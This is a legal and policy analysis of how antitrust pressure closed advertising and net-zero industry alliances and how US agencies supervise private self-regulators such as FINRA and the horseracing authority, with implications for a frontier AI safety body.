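Since 2019, US officials have used antitrust law against several industry bodies, and most of those bodies closed or weakened their rules before any court decided whether they had broken the law. An advertising alliance shut down within days of a private lawsuit that followed a congressional investigation. Alliances of insurers and banks closed after many of their largest members left, but an agreement between four carmakers and California survived. Legal risk does not explain every departure, because politics and commercial interests were changing too.

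| Body | Members | What officials did | What private plaintiffs did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Alliance for Responsible Media | Over 100 | House investigation; later, FTC orders against advertising agencies | X sued in August 2024 | Closed August 2024 |
| Net-Zero Insurance Alliance | 30 at its peak | Letter from 23 state attorneys general | No major suit | Closed April 2024 |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Nearly 150 at its peak | State demands for documents from six US banks | No major suit | Closed October 2025 |
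| Net Zero Asset Managers initiative | Over 325 when it suspended work | State inquiries; 11 states sued three large managers | No major suit | Suspended January 2025; dropped its 2050 commitment that October |
| Carmakers' agreement with California | 4 | Justice Department investigation | No major suit | Survived |

### The Global Alliance for Responsible Media

In June 2019, the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), a trade body based in Belgium, led 16 organizations in launching the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), according to WFA's *GARM* (2022). Earlier that year, a gunman had used Facebook to livestream his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. WFA (2024) says GARM was created in response to that attack and to earlier cases of brands' advertisements appearing beside terrorist material and child pornography.

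GARM's best-known product was the Brand Safety Floor, a list of harmful kinds of content that advertisers should not fund. Members could choose whether to adopt it. Swipe Insight's *Global Alliance for Responsible Media Discontinues Amid Elon Musk's Antitrust Lawsuit* puts the membership at over 100 advertisers, agencies and technology companies. GARM had two full-time employees, according to a Business Insider report relayed by Legal Insurrection (2024), a conservative blog.

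The House Judiciary Committee, under its Republican chairman Jim Jordan, began demanding GARM's documents in 2023. On July 10, 2024, it published a report accusing GARM of organizing boycotts. It also held a hearing that day on whether existing penalties and enforcement were enough to deter collusion in online advertising (House Judiciary Committee, *Collusion in the Global Alliance for Responsible Media*, 2024). Elon Musk, the owner of X (formerly Twitter), wrote the next day that the evidence left X no choice but to sue.

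On August 6, X sued WFA, Unilever, Mars, CVS Health and Ørsted (SHOOTonline), and it later added other defendants. On August 8, WFA's chief executive told members that GARM would stop work, and Fortune (2024) reported that it could not afford to fight the case. WFA confirmed the closure the next day, saying the allegations had "significantly drained its resources and finances".

The immediate cause was therefore a private lawsuit. The committee had no power to fine GARM or dissolve it, but its demands had already forced a two-person organization to hire lawyers. The committee's report also gave X internal emails that a private company could normally get only after filing a suit and surviving a motion to dismiss.

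### Did GARM organize a boycott?

X alleged that at least 18 GARM members stopped advertising on Twitter in November and December 2022 and that dozens of others cut back, according to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*. The committee's Republicans quoted an email in which GARM's leader mentioned having challenged Musk over brand safety and added that Twitter's revenue had since been 80% below forecast. An agreement among competitors to withdraw their spending could be a group boycott.

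WFA replied in *About GARM* that GARM took no part in members' decisions about where to advertise. The defendants told the court that X had not identified who agreed to anything, or when or where. WFA also credited GARM's tools with reducing the share of advertisements that appeared beside harmful content from 6.1% in 2020 to 1.7% in 2023. Platforms were changing their own moderation in those years, however, so the figures don't show how much of the fall was due to GARM.

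In *Delusion of Collusion*, the House Judiciary Committee's Democrats argued that advertisers had their own reasons to leave Twitter, and pointed to Musk's obscene public dismissal of them. He made that remark in November 2023, a year after the first advertisers left, so it cannot explain why they did. But in November 2022 Twitter began selling verification badges, which strangers used to impersonate well-known brands. A cautious advertiser might have left over that without consulting anyone.

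Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's case on March 26, 2026, holding that X had not shown the kind of harm antitrust law covers, even if a boycott had taken place, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). X had not alleged that the advertisers meant to help one of its rivals dominate the market, or that they tried to stop anyone else from buying space on X. She permanently dismissed the claims against WFA and the US companies, and dismissed some claims against foreign companies for lack of jurisdiction. A court also dismissed a similar suit by the video platform Rumble without ruling on its merits, according to JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit*.

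Although WFA had won in court, it settled with X on July 29, 2026, and announced that it "will not form or restart GARM or a similar initiative" (WFA, 2026). The announcement mentions no payment. WFA may have settled just to avoid the cost of an appeal, but its promise goes further than anything the court had ordered.

X continued its appeal against the remaining advertisers. On August 12 the Justice Department filed a brief supporting X, arguing that Judge Boyle had misjudged the question of harm (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Backs X Corp.'s 5th Circ. Advertiser Boycott Appeal*). The law professor John Yun made the related argument in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant* (2026) that when members of a trade association bargain jointly with a trading partner, the partner suffers the harm directly, as in *Professional Engineers* and *Trial Lawyers*. The American Antitrust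 Institute, which favours strong enforcement, also criticized Boyle's reasoning but took no position on whether X had plausibly alleged harm to competition.

The advertisers answered in November that X had sued only because it lost customers to competitors (Perlman, 2026, *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*). If X wins the appeal, trade bodies will find it harder to end such suits before the expensive exchange of documents begins.

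### The FTC's orders against advertising agencies

After GARM had closed, the FTC pursued the agencies that buy advertising for brands. Its first opportunity came when Omnicom wanted to buy a rival, Interpublic, for $13.5 billion, a deal the FTC could have tried to block. In June 2025 the FTC agreed to let the merger proceed on conditions. According to the FTC's (2025) analysis in the Federal Register, Omnicom may not make agreements with third parties that hinder advertising on the basis of political or ideological viewpoint, and it must cooperate with FTC investigations.

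The FTC approved the final order that September. It said that Omnicom could still avoid a publisher for political reasons if an individual client expressly told it to (FTC, 2025). The merger gave the FTC a strong bargaining position, because a company waiting to close a deal that large has little reason to spend a year contesting a condition on how it places advertisements. Public Knowledge objected in *The FTC’s Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* that the order ignored the merger's more likely effects on competition.

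On April 15, 2026, the FTC and eight states sued three more agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, according to PPC Land. The FTC alleged that the agencies had colluded since 2018 to set common brand-safety standards, first through an American trade association's committee and then through GARM. Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and ‘unlawful collusion’ between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu* reported that the agencies settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing. Havas accepted a similar order, and the Iowa Attorney General welcomed the result on July 2 in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Secures Victory to Restore Competition and Free Speech* (2026). All six of the largest agencies were then under FTC orders. One commissioner cast the only vote for each of the 2026 complaints, and the other did not take part.

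The FTC's theory differs from the one Boyle rejected. X claimed that it had lost revenue, while the FTC claimed that the agencies' clients were harmed because the agencies all adopted the same minimum instead of competing to offer the best brand-safety tools. WFA responds that brands used GARM's material to develop their own standards. Evidence about what the agencies offered clients before and after 2018 could have tested both claims, but the cases settled, so no court weighed any such evidence.

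The FTC's theory is a greater threat to AI safety bodies than X's. If developers adopt a common minimum safeguard, they could face the claim that they would otherwise have competed to offer better ones. They could reply that every developer is still free to exceed the minimum. That seems a good answer, but the advertising agencies could have given it too. The orders forbid agreements on common brand-safety standards, so even a new body not founded by WFA would struggle to do GARM's work with the largest agencies.

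### The net-zero alliances

Financial companies formed several alliances around 2021 to bring their lending, insurance and investments into line with net-zero emissions by 2050. Republican state attorneys general argued that competitors who jointly promised to finance fewer emissions were agreeing to do less business with oil, gas and coal companies. They said this would restrict credit or insurance and raise energy prices. The alliances replied that each member set its own targets and chose its own customers.

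The insurers left first. Their alliance started with eight members in July 2021 and grew to 30. Munich Re left in March 2023, citing antitrust risk, and Zurich and Hannover Re followed in April. Twenty-three state attorneys general wrote to the members on May 15, demanding information about their commitments. Swiss Re, AXA, Allianz and SCOR left by the end of the month. In July the alliance stopped requiring members to set targets, but fewer than half its members remained when the United Nations Environment Programme closed it in April 2024 and set up a discussion forum in its place.

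These exits are the best evidence in the net-zero cases that official pressure works. They came within two weeks of the letter, while Joe Biden was president and federal policy still favoured climate action. US states regulate insurance, so insurers with American business had reason to take state officials seriously. But Munich Re's exit before the letter shows that companies were already worried about the law.

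The banks took much longer to leave. In October 2022, 19 states demanded documents from the six largest US banks about their membership of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, and all six stayed for another two years. Goldman Sachs left on December 6, 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan had followed by January 7, 2025. Canadian banks left next (ESG Dive, 2025), followed by Japanese and European banks, including HSBC, Barclays and UBS in July and August 2025.

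Singapore Law Watch (2025) attributes the first bank exits to fear of antitrust suits. The states' demands were already two years old, so they alone cannot explain the timing. Trump's victory made federal support for the states' position likely, and AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) links the exits to his promotion of oil and gas. The banks also risked losing business in Texas, where officials were reviewing whether a state law against boycotting energy companies barred alliance members from underwriting public bonds.

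Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* found that Wells Fargo abandoned its climate targets while the other five large US banks kept theirs. Those five would probably have dropped their targets when they left the alliance if they had simply lost interest in climate policy. This suggests that for most of the banks the problem was belonging to a group. However, keeping a distant target is easy, so the banks may have cared less about meeting it than they once claimed.

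The same article, which the Sierra Club wrote to criticize the banks, cites studies showing that they continued to finance new fossil-fuel projects. This heavy lending weakens the attorneys general's case, because a plaintiff would need to show that the alliance caused energy companies to lose credit.

The banking alliance tried to keep its members by loosening its rules. In April 2025 it dropped the requirement to align with a 1.5°C limit on warming, and Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) describes the new guidance as more flexible. In August it suspended its activities and asked members to vote on replacing membership with published guidance, according to UNEP FI (2025), the UN finance programme that hosted it. The members agreed, and the alliance closed on October 3. Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members*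 (2025) reported that the alliance's guidance would stay available.

Asset managers faced the most direct legal threat. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, alleging that the firms had used their shareholdings to reduce coal production. BlackRock left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative on January 9, 2025, telling clients that membership had led to legal inquiries from public officials. The initiative suspended its work four days later. In August a judge allowed most of the states' claims to proceed, though they concern the managers' conduct, not the initiative's legality. By October the initiative had decided to stop asking members to commit to net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

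### How one departure can empty an alliance

An industry body can lose all its members even if most of them would rather stay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an alliance gives each member a yearly benefit of $100,000 times the number of members. With ten members, the alliance is worth $1 million a year to each.

Officials then send a letter, and every member works out that an investigation or lawsuit would cost it $10 million. The most exposed member puts the chance of this at 10.5% a year, the next at 9.5%, and so on down to 1.5% for the least exposed. Each member's expected legal cost is its estimated chance multiplied by $10 million, and a member leaves if that cost is higher than its benefit.

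| Members remaining | Benefit to each | Expected legal cost of the most exposed | Its decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,000,000 | $1,050,000 | Leaves |
| 9 | $900,000 | $950,000 | Leaves |
| 8 | $800,000 | $850,000 | Leaves |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 1 | $100,000 | $150,000 | Leaves |

When the letter arrives, nine of the ten members still gain more from the alliance than they expect to lose. But the first departure reduces each remaining member's benefit by $100,000, which is enough to make the next one leave, and the departures continue until nobody is left. If the most exposed member had estimated its risk at 9.9%, its expected cost would have been $990,000 and all ten would have stayed. So officials may need to frighten only one member, and a body may be able to survive by paying part of that member's legal costs.

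Whether one member's departure leads to others depends on how much members benefit from each other's presence. If the alliance were worth $1 million to each member regardless of how many belonged, the first departure would not lead to others. Much of what the Frontier Model Forum offers would lose value as members left, because its information sharing is reciprocal, and this could lead more members to leave. Its published jailbreak ratings would lose less of their value, since anyone can use them.

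The order in which banks left fits the example fairly well. US banks, which were the most exposed, left first, followed by Canadian banks, several of which have large US businesses. But a change in US politics would probably have produced the same order. Looser rules can also fail to stop members from leaving, because they may reduce the benefit of membership along with the legal risk. Members have less to show their customers when an alliance no longer requires much of them.

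### The four carmakers

Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced an agreement with California's air regulator in July 2019 to cut their new cars' greenhouse gas emissions by 3.7% a year for model years 2022 to 2026. The Trump administration was planning much weaker national rules at the time, and Trump attacked the companies on Twitter in August. By September 6 the Justice Department was investigating them, according to press reports summarized in JURIST's *DOJ investigating automakers over California emissions agreement* (2019).

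The department wanted to know whether the companies had agreed on the terms among themselves before dealing with the state, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by PYMNTS. The question was reasonable, because an environmental purpose would not excuse an agreement between competitors to limit what they sell. Makan Delrahim, who ran the Antitrust Division, defended the investigation on those grounds. The companies had a strong defense, because antitrust law generally protects joint efforts to persuade a government, and a state agency had negotiated the terms.

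Democrats suggested that the department was retaliating to deter other carmakers from joining, the Washington Examiner reported. The best evidence for this came from John Elias, a career official in the Antitrust Division, who told the House Judiciary Committee in June 2020 that the division's political leaders had ordered the investigation the day after Trump's tweets. The timing makes a political motive likely, though it does not rule out a genuine legal concern.

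On February 7, 2020, the U.S. Department of Justice told four automakers that it had closed its antitrust investigation of their California emissions deal without taking action (Shepardson, 2020, *U.S. ends antitrust probe of four automakers over California emissions deal*). PYMNTS reported that officials had concluded the companies broke no antitrust law. The department published no explanation (Davenport, 2020, *DOJ Drops Antitrust Probe Against Automakers That Sided With California*). In a letter in the House hearing record, the department acknowledged that its written answers to the Senate had referred to an ongoing investigation after the reported closure (U.S. Department of Justice, 2020).

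None of the four carmakers left the agreement. California had assured each of them about the rules its cars would have to meet, and that assurance would have kept most of its value even if another company had dropped out. Unlike GARM, they could also easily afford lawyers for a five-month investigation. In August 2020 all four signed binding versions of the agreement, and Volvo joined them. The investigation may still have discouraged other companies from joining. Press reports in August 2019 described Mercedes-Benz as preparing to join, but it never did.

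## What does a body give up when a government agency must approve its rules?

A body that needs an agency's approval for its rules gives up the final say over them. In the United States, the agency can often also rewrite the rules later, cancel the body's penalties and withdraw its recognition. Courts require much of this control because, under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may exercise regulatory power only if it is subordinate to a government agency. Courts have tended to demand closer supervision of more coercive powers. In return, the body gets rules that firms must follow and some protection from lawsuits.

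The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulator, is the best-known American example. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a frontier AI body modeled on it.

### How FINRA gets its powers

FINRA is a private nonprofit with the same federal tax status as the Frontier Model Forum. Its members fund it, and the government appoints none of its directors. Its powers come from its registration with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) under the Maloney Act of 1938.

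To register, an association must convince the SEC that it can police its members and that its rules meet certain conditions. It must admit any qualified broker, charge fair dues, give accused members a fair hearing and include directors who represent investors. It may not restrict competition more than the purposes of the securities laws require. The SEC has 90 days after publishing an application to grant it or begin proceedings that could end in refusal. These conditions would address several complaints about the Frontier Model Forum, which can turn away a start-up without giving a reason.

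Under the 1938 law, brokers could choose whether to join a registered association, although members could deny non-members the discounts they gave each other. In 1983 Congress required almost every broker that deals with the public to belong to one. FINRA is the only such association open to most of them, so a broker that it expels loses its business.

The SEC can also act against FINRA itself. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan's opinion in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lists the main powers. The SEC can investigate brokers directly, enforce FINRA's rules in its place, take away its authority to enforce them, remove its directors for cause and end its recognition. The SEC has never ended FINRA's recognition, probably because it would then have to supervise more than 3,000 firms without FINRA's help. FINRA's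 usefulness to the SEC gives it some bargaining power that the statute does not mention.

### From draft to binding rule

A new FINRA rule usually starts with the staff, who often publish a draft for comment before the board votes on it. FINRA then files the proposed rule with the SEC, explaining its purpose and likely effect on competition. The SEC publishes the filing for public comment.

The SEC has 45 days from publication, or 90 if it extends the period, to approve a proposed rule, reject it or open proceedings on whether to reject it. Those proceedings can last until 180 days after publication, or 240 with another extension. The SEC must approve a rule it finds consistent with the securities laws, and must explain any rejection. If it misses the final deadline, the rule counts as approved.

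This procedure has published criteria, stated reasons, deadlines and a right to go to court, which make it easier to tell oversight from pressure. But the criteria include phrases as broad as "the public interest", and FINRA can put off the deadlines by agreeing to an extension or by withdrawing a filing and resubmitting it. It has reason to do either when SEC staff signal that the SEC would otherwise reject the filing.

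Fees, minor changes and interpretations of existing rules take effect as soon as FINRA files them, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. An AI body would benefit from a similar route because it could update a jailbreak rating the day a new technique appeared, and the agency could object afterwards.

The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative. Since 1975 it has been able to add to or delete from the rules of any securities self-regulator after giving notice and hearing objections. The Supreme Court described this power very broadly in 1987, but it has limits. In 1988 the SEC used it to stop stock exchanges and FINRA's predecessor from listing companies that had reduced their existing shareholders' voting rights. A federal appeals court struck down the change in 1990, in *Business Roundtable v. SEC*, because Congress had not given the SEC general authority over how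 companies govern themselves.

Approval also gives outsiders a way to challenge a private rule in court. In 2021 the SEC approved a Nasdaq rule that asked listed companies to have diverse boards or explain why they did not. Opponents sued the SEC over its approval, and in December 2024 the Fifth Circuit threw the rule out by nine votes to eight. If a purely private association had adopted the same policy, opponents would have had no agency decision to challenge.

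### Review of discipline

FINRA's enforcement staff bring a case before a panel of one FINRA hearing officer and, usually, two people from the industry. The losing side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council. After that, a broker can ask the SEC to review the decision and then take the case to a federal appeals court. The SEC can also review a decision on its own initiative.

The SEC reviews whether the broker did what FINRA found, whether that broke the rules, and whether FINRA applied the rules in keeping with the securities laws. It can cancel or reduce a penalty but cannot increase one. Under FINRA's rules, an appeal to the SEC automatically suspends a fine, but an expulsion stays in force unless the SEC orders otherwise. Expulsion, the harshest penalty, could therefore take effect before any government official reviewed it, which led to the lawsuit by Alpine Securities described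 below.

### From *Carter Coal* to *Consumers' Research*

The constitutional rule behind these arrangements comes from two coal cases. A 1935 law let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal, together with a majority of the miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the rules were made by private parties whose interests might conflict with those of the competitors they bound.

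Congress tried again in 1937. Boards of coal producers still did much of the work and could propose minimum prices, but a government commission had to approve the prices and could change them. The Supreme Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers were subordinate to the commission.

For decades the doctrine rarely decided a case. Then in 2013, a federal appeals court used it to strike down a law that let Amtrak, the passenger railroad, help write standards that freight railroads had to follow. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2015 because it considered Amtrak part of the government, so it did not decide how much supervision a private body needs.

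The Court considered a private body's role in regulation again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission relies on a private company to manage a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. The company prepares financial projections, and the commission uses them to calculate what telecom firms must pay. The Court upheld the arrangement because the commission kept the final decision. The doctrine was easy to apply because the company could not investigate or punish anyone.

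### The horseracing cases

In 2020 Congress recognized a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Authority submits its rules to the FTC, which has 60 days to act on them after publication. Congress copied most of this design from FINRA's but did not give the FTC the power to change rules on its own initiative.

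The FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute, even one it thought unwise. When people objected to the Authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's policy choices. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit held the law unconstitutional on its face, meaning in every possible application, because the FTC was in effect working under the private body.

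Congress amended the law within six weeks. It kept the Authority's powers in place and let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, in wording taken from the law on FINRA. According to *Off to the Races* (2026) by FBT Gibbons, a law firm with horseracing clients, all three appeals courts to consider the amended rulemaking system have accepted it. Members of the industry had brought the lawsuit to escape a private regulator, but it led to more government control over the rules.

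The courts disagree about enforcement. The Authority and its contractor can investigate, issue subpoenas, search stables, impose fines and sue for injunctions. The FTC can review a fine afterwards, but it has no part in deciding whom to investigate, and the statute gives it no role in the lawsuits. By June 2026 the Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings. In one case that Duncan described, the Authority's investigators searched a veterinarian's trailer, where he had left two buckets of a newly banned substance. The Authority fined him $5,000 and suspended him for 14 months. An administrative judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to hear his appeal.

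The Sixth Circuit upheld the enforcement system in 2023, reasoning that the FTC could use its new power to restrain the Authority, for example by banning overbroad subpoenas or requiring the Authority to get approval before filing lawsuits. The Fifth Circuit disagreed in 2024, and the Eighth Circuit sided with the Sixth later that year. On June 30, 2025, the Supreme Court set aside all three judgments and told the courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. The Authority said that day that it remained fully operational (HISA, 2025).

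The split continued after the Supreme Court's instruction. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law again in December 2025, and the Fifth Circuit again struck down its enforcement provisions on June 11, 2026. Duncan compared the system to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, subject to later police review. He argued that everyone would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law, even if the police later cancelled some tickets. He also rejected the Sixth Circuit's solution because, he said, an agency cannot use its rules to change a division of labour that Congress set in the statute.

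The Fifth Circuit has the better argument about injunctions, because the FTC has no role before or after the Authority sues. Its argument is weaker on investigations and fines, because the FTC can change the procedural rules for both and reconsider each fine from scratch. But this review is less useful when penalties take effect immediately, and many accused people settle before the FTC sees the case.

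The Fifth Circuit put its own ruling on hold, so in July 2026 the Authority was still enforcing its rules in most of the states that court covers. On May 15, Oklahoma and other challengers had asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision, according to the docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). The government responded in August. In its opening question, the *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) describes the Authority as a private entity that proposes rules and assists the FTC, the role *Adkins* allows. In October, *Fla. Horse Trainer Asks Court To Toss Doping Sanctions* (Minsky, 2026) reported that a trainer had asked a Florida court to cancel his penalties, arguing in part that a private regulator had overstepped its authority.

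### *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*

Alpine Securities, a small brokerage in Utah, raised a similar objection to FINRA. A FINRA panel decided in 2022 to expel the firm for overcharging customers and misusing their money, and ordered it to stop in the meantime. In 2023 FINRA's staff alleged that Alpine had violated that order thousands of times, and they sought to expel it through a faster procedure. Alpine sued, arguing that a private body could not put it out of business without the government's agreement.

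In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the case or the time for requesting a review had passed. The court found that Alpine would probably win on this one point. The law requires brokers to belong to FINRA, so expelling a firm amounts to closing it, and its customers and staff might leave before the SEC could rule in its favour. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

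The ruling covered only what should happen while the lawsuit continued, and it let FINRA carry on with its hearing. One of the three judges would have gone further and stopped the proceeding, because he thought FINRA was probably exercising executive power unlawfully. In the horseracing case, Duncan expressly took no position on whether FINRA's arrangement is constitutional, but noted that earlier rulings in FINRA's favour had not addressed a challenge to its enforcement power.

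### More binding power, more government control

Taken together, these cases link the power a private body exercises to the control an agency must have over it.

| What the private body does | Example | Control that courts have required |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes voluntary guidance | Frontier Model Forum | None under this doctrine |
| Prepares figures for an agency | Administrator of the phone and internet fund | The agency makes the final decision |
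| Proposes binding rules | Horseracing Authority | The agency can change the rules on policy grounds |
| Expels a firm from its industry | FINRA, in *Alpine* | The agency can review the expulsion before it takes effect |
| Investigates, fines and sues | Horseracing Authority | Fifth Circuit: the agency must control enforcement from the start. Sixth Circuit: it is enough that the agency could restrain enforcement through rules |

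The harder a harm is to undo, the earlier the agency must have control. An agency can correct a bad projection before anyone pays, but it cannot easily restore a closed brokerage or undo a search.

Suppose Congress gave a private AI body the power to set a release threshold, inspect laboratories and fine developers that broke the rule. To survive in the Sixth Circuit, the law would have to let an agency rewrite the threshold and the inspection rules. To be safe in the Fifth Circuit, it would probably also have to let the agency conduct its own inspections, stop the body's investigations and bring any lawsuits itself. Duncan compared the Authority unfavourably with FINRA because the FTC could not remove its directors or end its recognition, so careful drafters would also give the agency those two powers. Each added power would make the law easier to defend in court but would give an administration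 more control over the body.

A body that only publishes tests avoids all this, but any developer can ignore its tests. If Congress required developers to meet whatever standard the body published next, the body would be making law without supervision, even though its charter had not changed. A statute could avoid this by adopting one dated version of the standard, or by having an agency review each new version.

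### Control through appointments and budgets

Congress can also let officials choose who runs a body, as it did with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines the firms that audit public companies. The accounting profession had largely regulated itself until the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, and Congress created the board in 2002 to take over. Under the statute, the board is a private nonprofit and not a government agency, but the SEC appoints all five members, approves its rules and votes on its budget every year.

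| Question | FINRA | Accounting board |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the leaders? | Members elect some directors; the board chooses the rest | The SEC |
| Who pays? | Member firms | Public companies and brokers, through a fee the SEC approves |
| Who approves the rules? | The SEC | The SEC |
| Who may overrule a decision? | The SEC, then the courts | The SEC, then the courts |
| Who can end its role? | The SEC or Congress | Congress; the SEC can limit its enforcement work |

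Congress gave the board some protection by letting the SEC remove members only for good cause, such as serious misconduct. A small accounting firm under investigation challenged this limit in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010). Both sides agreed that the board was part of the government for constitutional purposes, despite its private form. The Supreme Court assumed that the president also needed a reason to remove an SEC commissioner, and held five to four that two layers of protection left the president with too little control over the board. It struck down the board members' protection but left the rest of the law in place, so the SEC can now dismiss them at will.

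The SEC has since changed the board's leadership after each change of party in the White House. In December 2017, under a Republican chairman, the SEC named five new board members. In June 2021, under a Democratic chairman, it removed the board's chairman and sought candidates for every seat. In July 2025, with Republicans back in charge, the board's next chair resigned, reportedly at the request of the SEC's new chairman. Some of these changes may have had other reasons. In 2017, for example, the board was dealing with a scandal in which its employees had leaked inspection plans to the audit firm KPMG. But after three turnovers in eight years, board members have good reason to pay attention to what the SEC wants.

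In November 2024 the board adopted a rule requiring large audit firms to publish figures about their work, such as staff turnover and the hours partners spend on audits. The SEC had not approved the rule when Donald Trump took office in January 2025 and the commission's leadership changed. The board withdrew it in February. The SEC never had to reject the rule, so it would not appear in a count of rejections.

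The SEC can also put pressure on the board through its budget. The board spent several years expanding its inspections and enforcement, and its 2025 budget was about $400 million. For 2026, the SEC approved a budget about 9% smaller, with much lower pay for board members. Lower spending could simply be good management, since shareholders ultimately pay for audit fees. But it also limits how many inspections the board can carry out, whatever its rules require.

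In 2020, the first Trump administration proposed abolishing the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and moving its work into the SEC, and the House of Representatives passed a bill to do so in May 2025. Congress dropped the provision after the Senate parliamentarian found that it did not belong in a budget bill. Supporters argued that the merger would remove duplication, which is plausible because the SEC already approves most of what the board does.

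*Free Enterprise Fund* and the horseracing cases leave Congress with two main designs for a body with binding power. If government officials have permanent power to appoint its leaders, courts are likely to treat it as part of the government, and its leaders must answer to the president through someone who can remove them. If private people choose the leaders, courts will treat it as private and require an agency to supervise its work.

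### How the president's control reaches the body

Presidents once had limited control over the agencies that supervise these bodies. Congress allowed the president to remove FTC members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In March 2025 President Trump removed the FTC's two Democratic members without claiming any of those grounds. The dismissal letters said only that their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities", according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026).

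One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove the officials who exercise it. In the majority's view, the FTC exercises that power when it issues binding rules, decides cases and sues in the government's name. The dissenters replied that the Constitution does not mention removal, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

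The decision concerned only the FTC, but Congress has given similar protection to the leaders of more than two dozen agencies, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down limits on removing FTC members, overturning 90-year-old ruling*. The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently in a separate case the same day, but the SEC has no such exception. The securities laws never expressly limited the president's power to remove SEC commissioners, although courts and presidents had long assumed some limit. Since the SEC, like the FTC, writes rules, decides cases and files lawsuits, that assumption is very unlikely to hold.

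Presidential control therefore reaches the FTC and the Horseracing Authority directly, and almost certainly reaches the SEC, FINRA and the accounting board too. The president can use it without giving any of these bodies an order. Suppose an AI body asked its supervising agency to approve a 60-day testing period before each release, and the president wanted faster releases. The president could tell the agency's commissioners to reject the rule and replace any who refused. If the rule were already in force, the new commissioners could begin proceedings to repeal it. The AI body's board would still be in office and officially independent, but it would probably be wary of proposing another testing period.

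The president's power has limits. *Slaughter* did not let presidents dismiss the directors of private bodies, and it left open whether they can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials appointed by an agency, such as the members of the accounting board. Courts can still overturn an agency decision that has no reasonable explanation or goes beyond the statute. Congress can also require a minimum number of commissioners, or more than a simple majority, for an agency to act. The Congressional Research Service warns that such requirements could stop an agency from acting quickly, or at all. An AI body might then face less interference from the White House but be unable to get its rules approved.

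A February 2025 executive order had already required agencies such as the SEC to send their significant regulations to the White House for review. The order probably does not cover the SEC's approval of an ordinary FINRA rule, because that approval is a decision on a single filing. It could cover a major SEC regulation that rewrote FINRA's rules. *Slaughter* makes such orders easier to enforce, because commissioners who ignore them can lose their jobs.

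Democratic accountability is also an argument for this chain of control. Few people choose FINRA's directors, and nobody outside the industry can vote them out, but voters can at least hold a president responsible for what the SEC allows FINRA to do. The argument is strongest for broad policy choices, such as how much risk the public should accept from a new AI model. It is weaker for technical findings, such as whether a particular model helped testers build a weapon, because the answer should not depend on who is president.

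### What approval gives in return

Government approval makes a body's rules enforceable. If the Frontier Model Forum asks a member to follow its guidance, the member can leave and keep selling its models, whereas a broker who leaves FINRA can no longer deal with the public. Much of FINRA's power comes from this restriction. In *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011), a federal appeals court held that FINRA could not sue to collect its fines, but brokers who want to stay in business pay anyway because FINRA can otherwise suspend or expel them.

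An approved body also gets legal protection. Courts have held that securities self-regulators cannot be liable for damages over their regulatory work, partly because the SEC supervises it. Supervision can also block antitrust claims, even where state-action immunity does not apply because no state is involved. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had told its members to cut off two Texas dealers without giving the dealers a reason or a hearing. The SEC had no power to review that decision, and the Supreme Court allowed an antitrust claim. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court rejected a claim over fixed commissions, which would normally be price fixing, because the SEC had the power to supervise the rates and was actively using it.

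The protection in *Gordon* lasted only as long as the SEC tolerated the practice. The SEC had already decided to end fixed commissions and did so in May 1975. An AI body that relied on an agency to protect a common release threshold could likewise lose that protection if the agency changed its policy.

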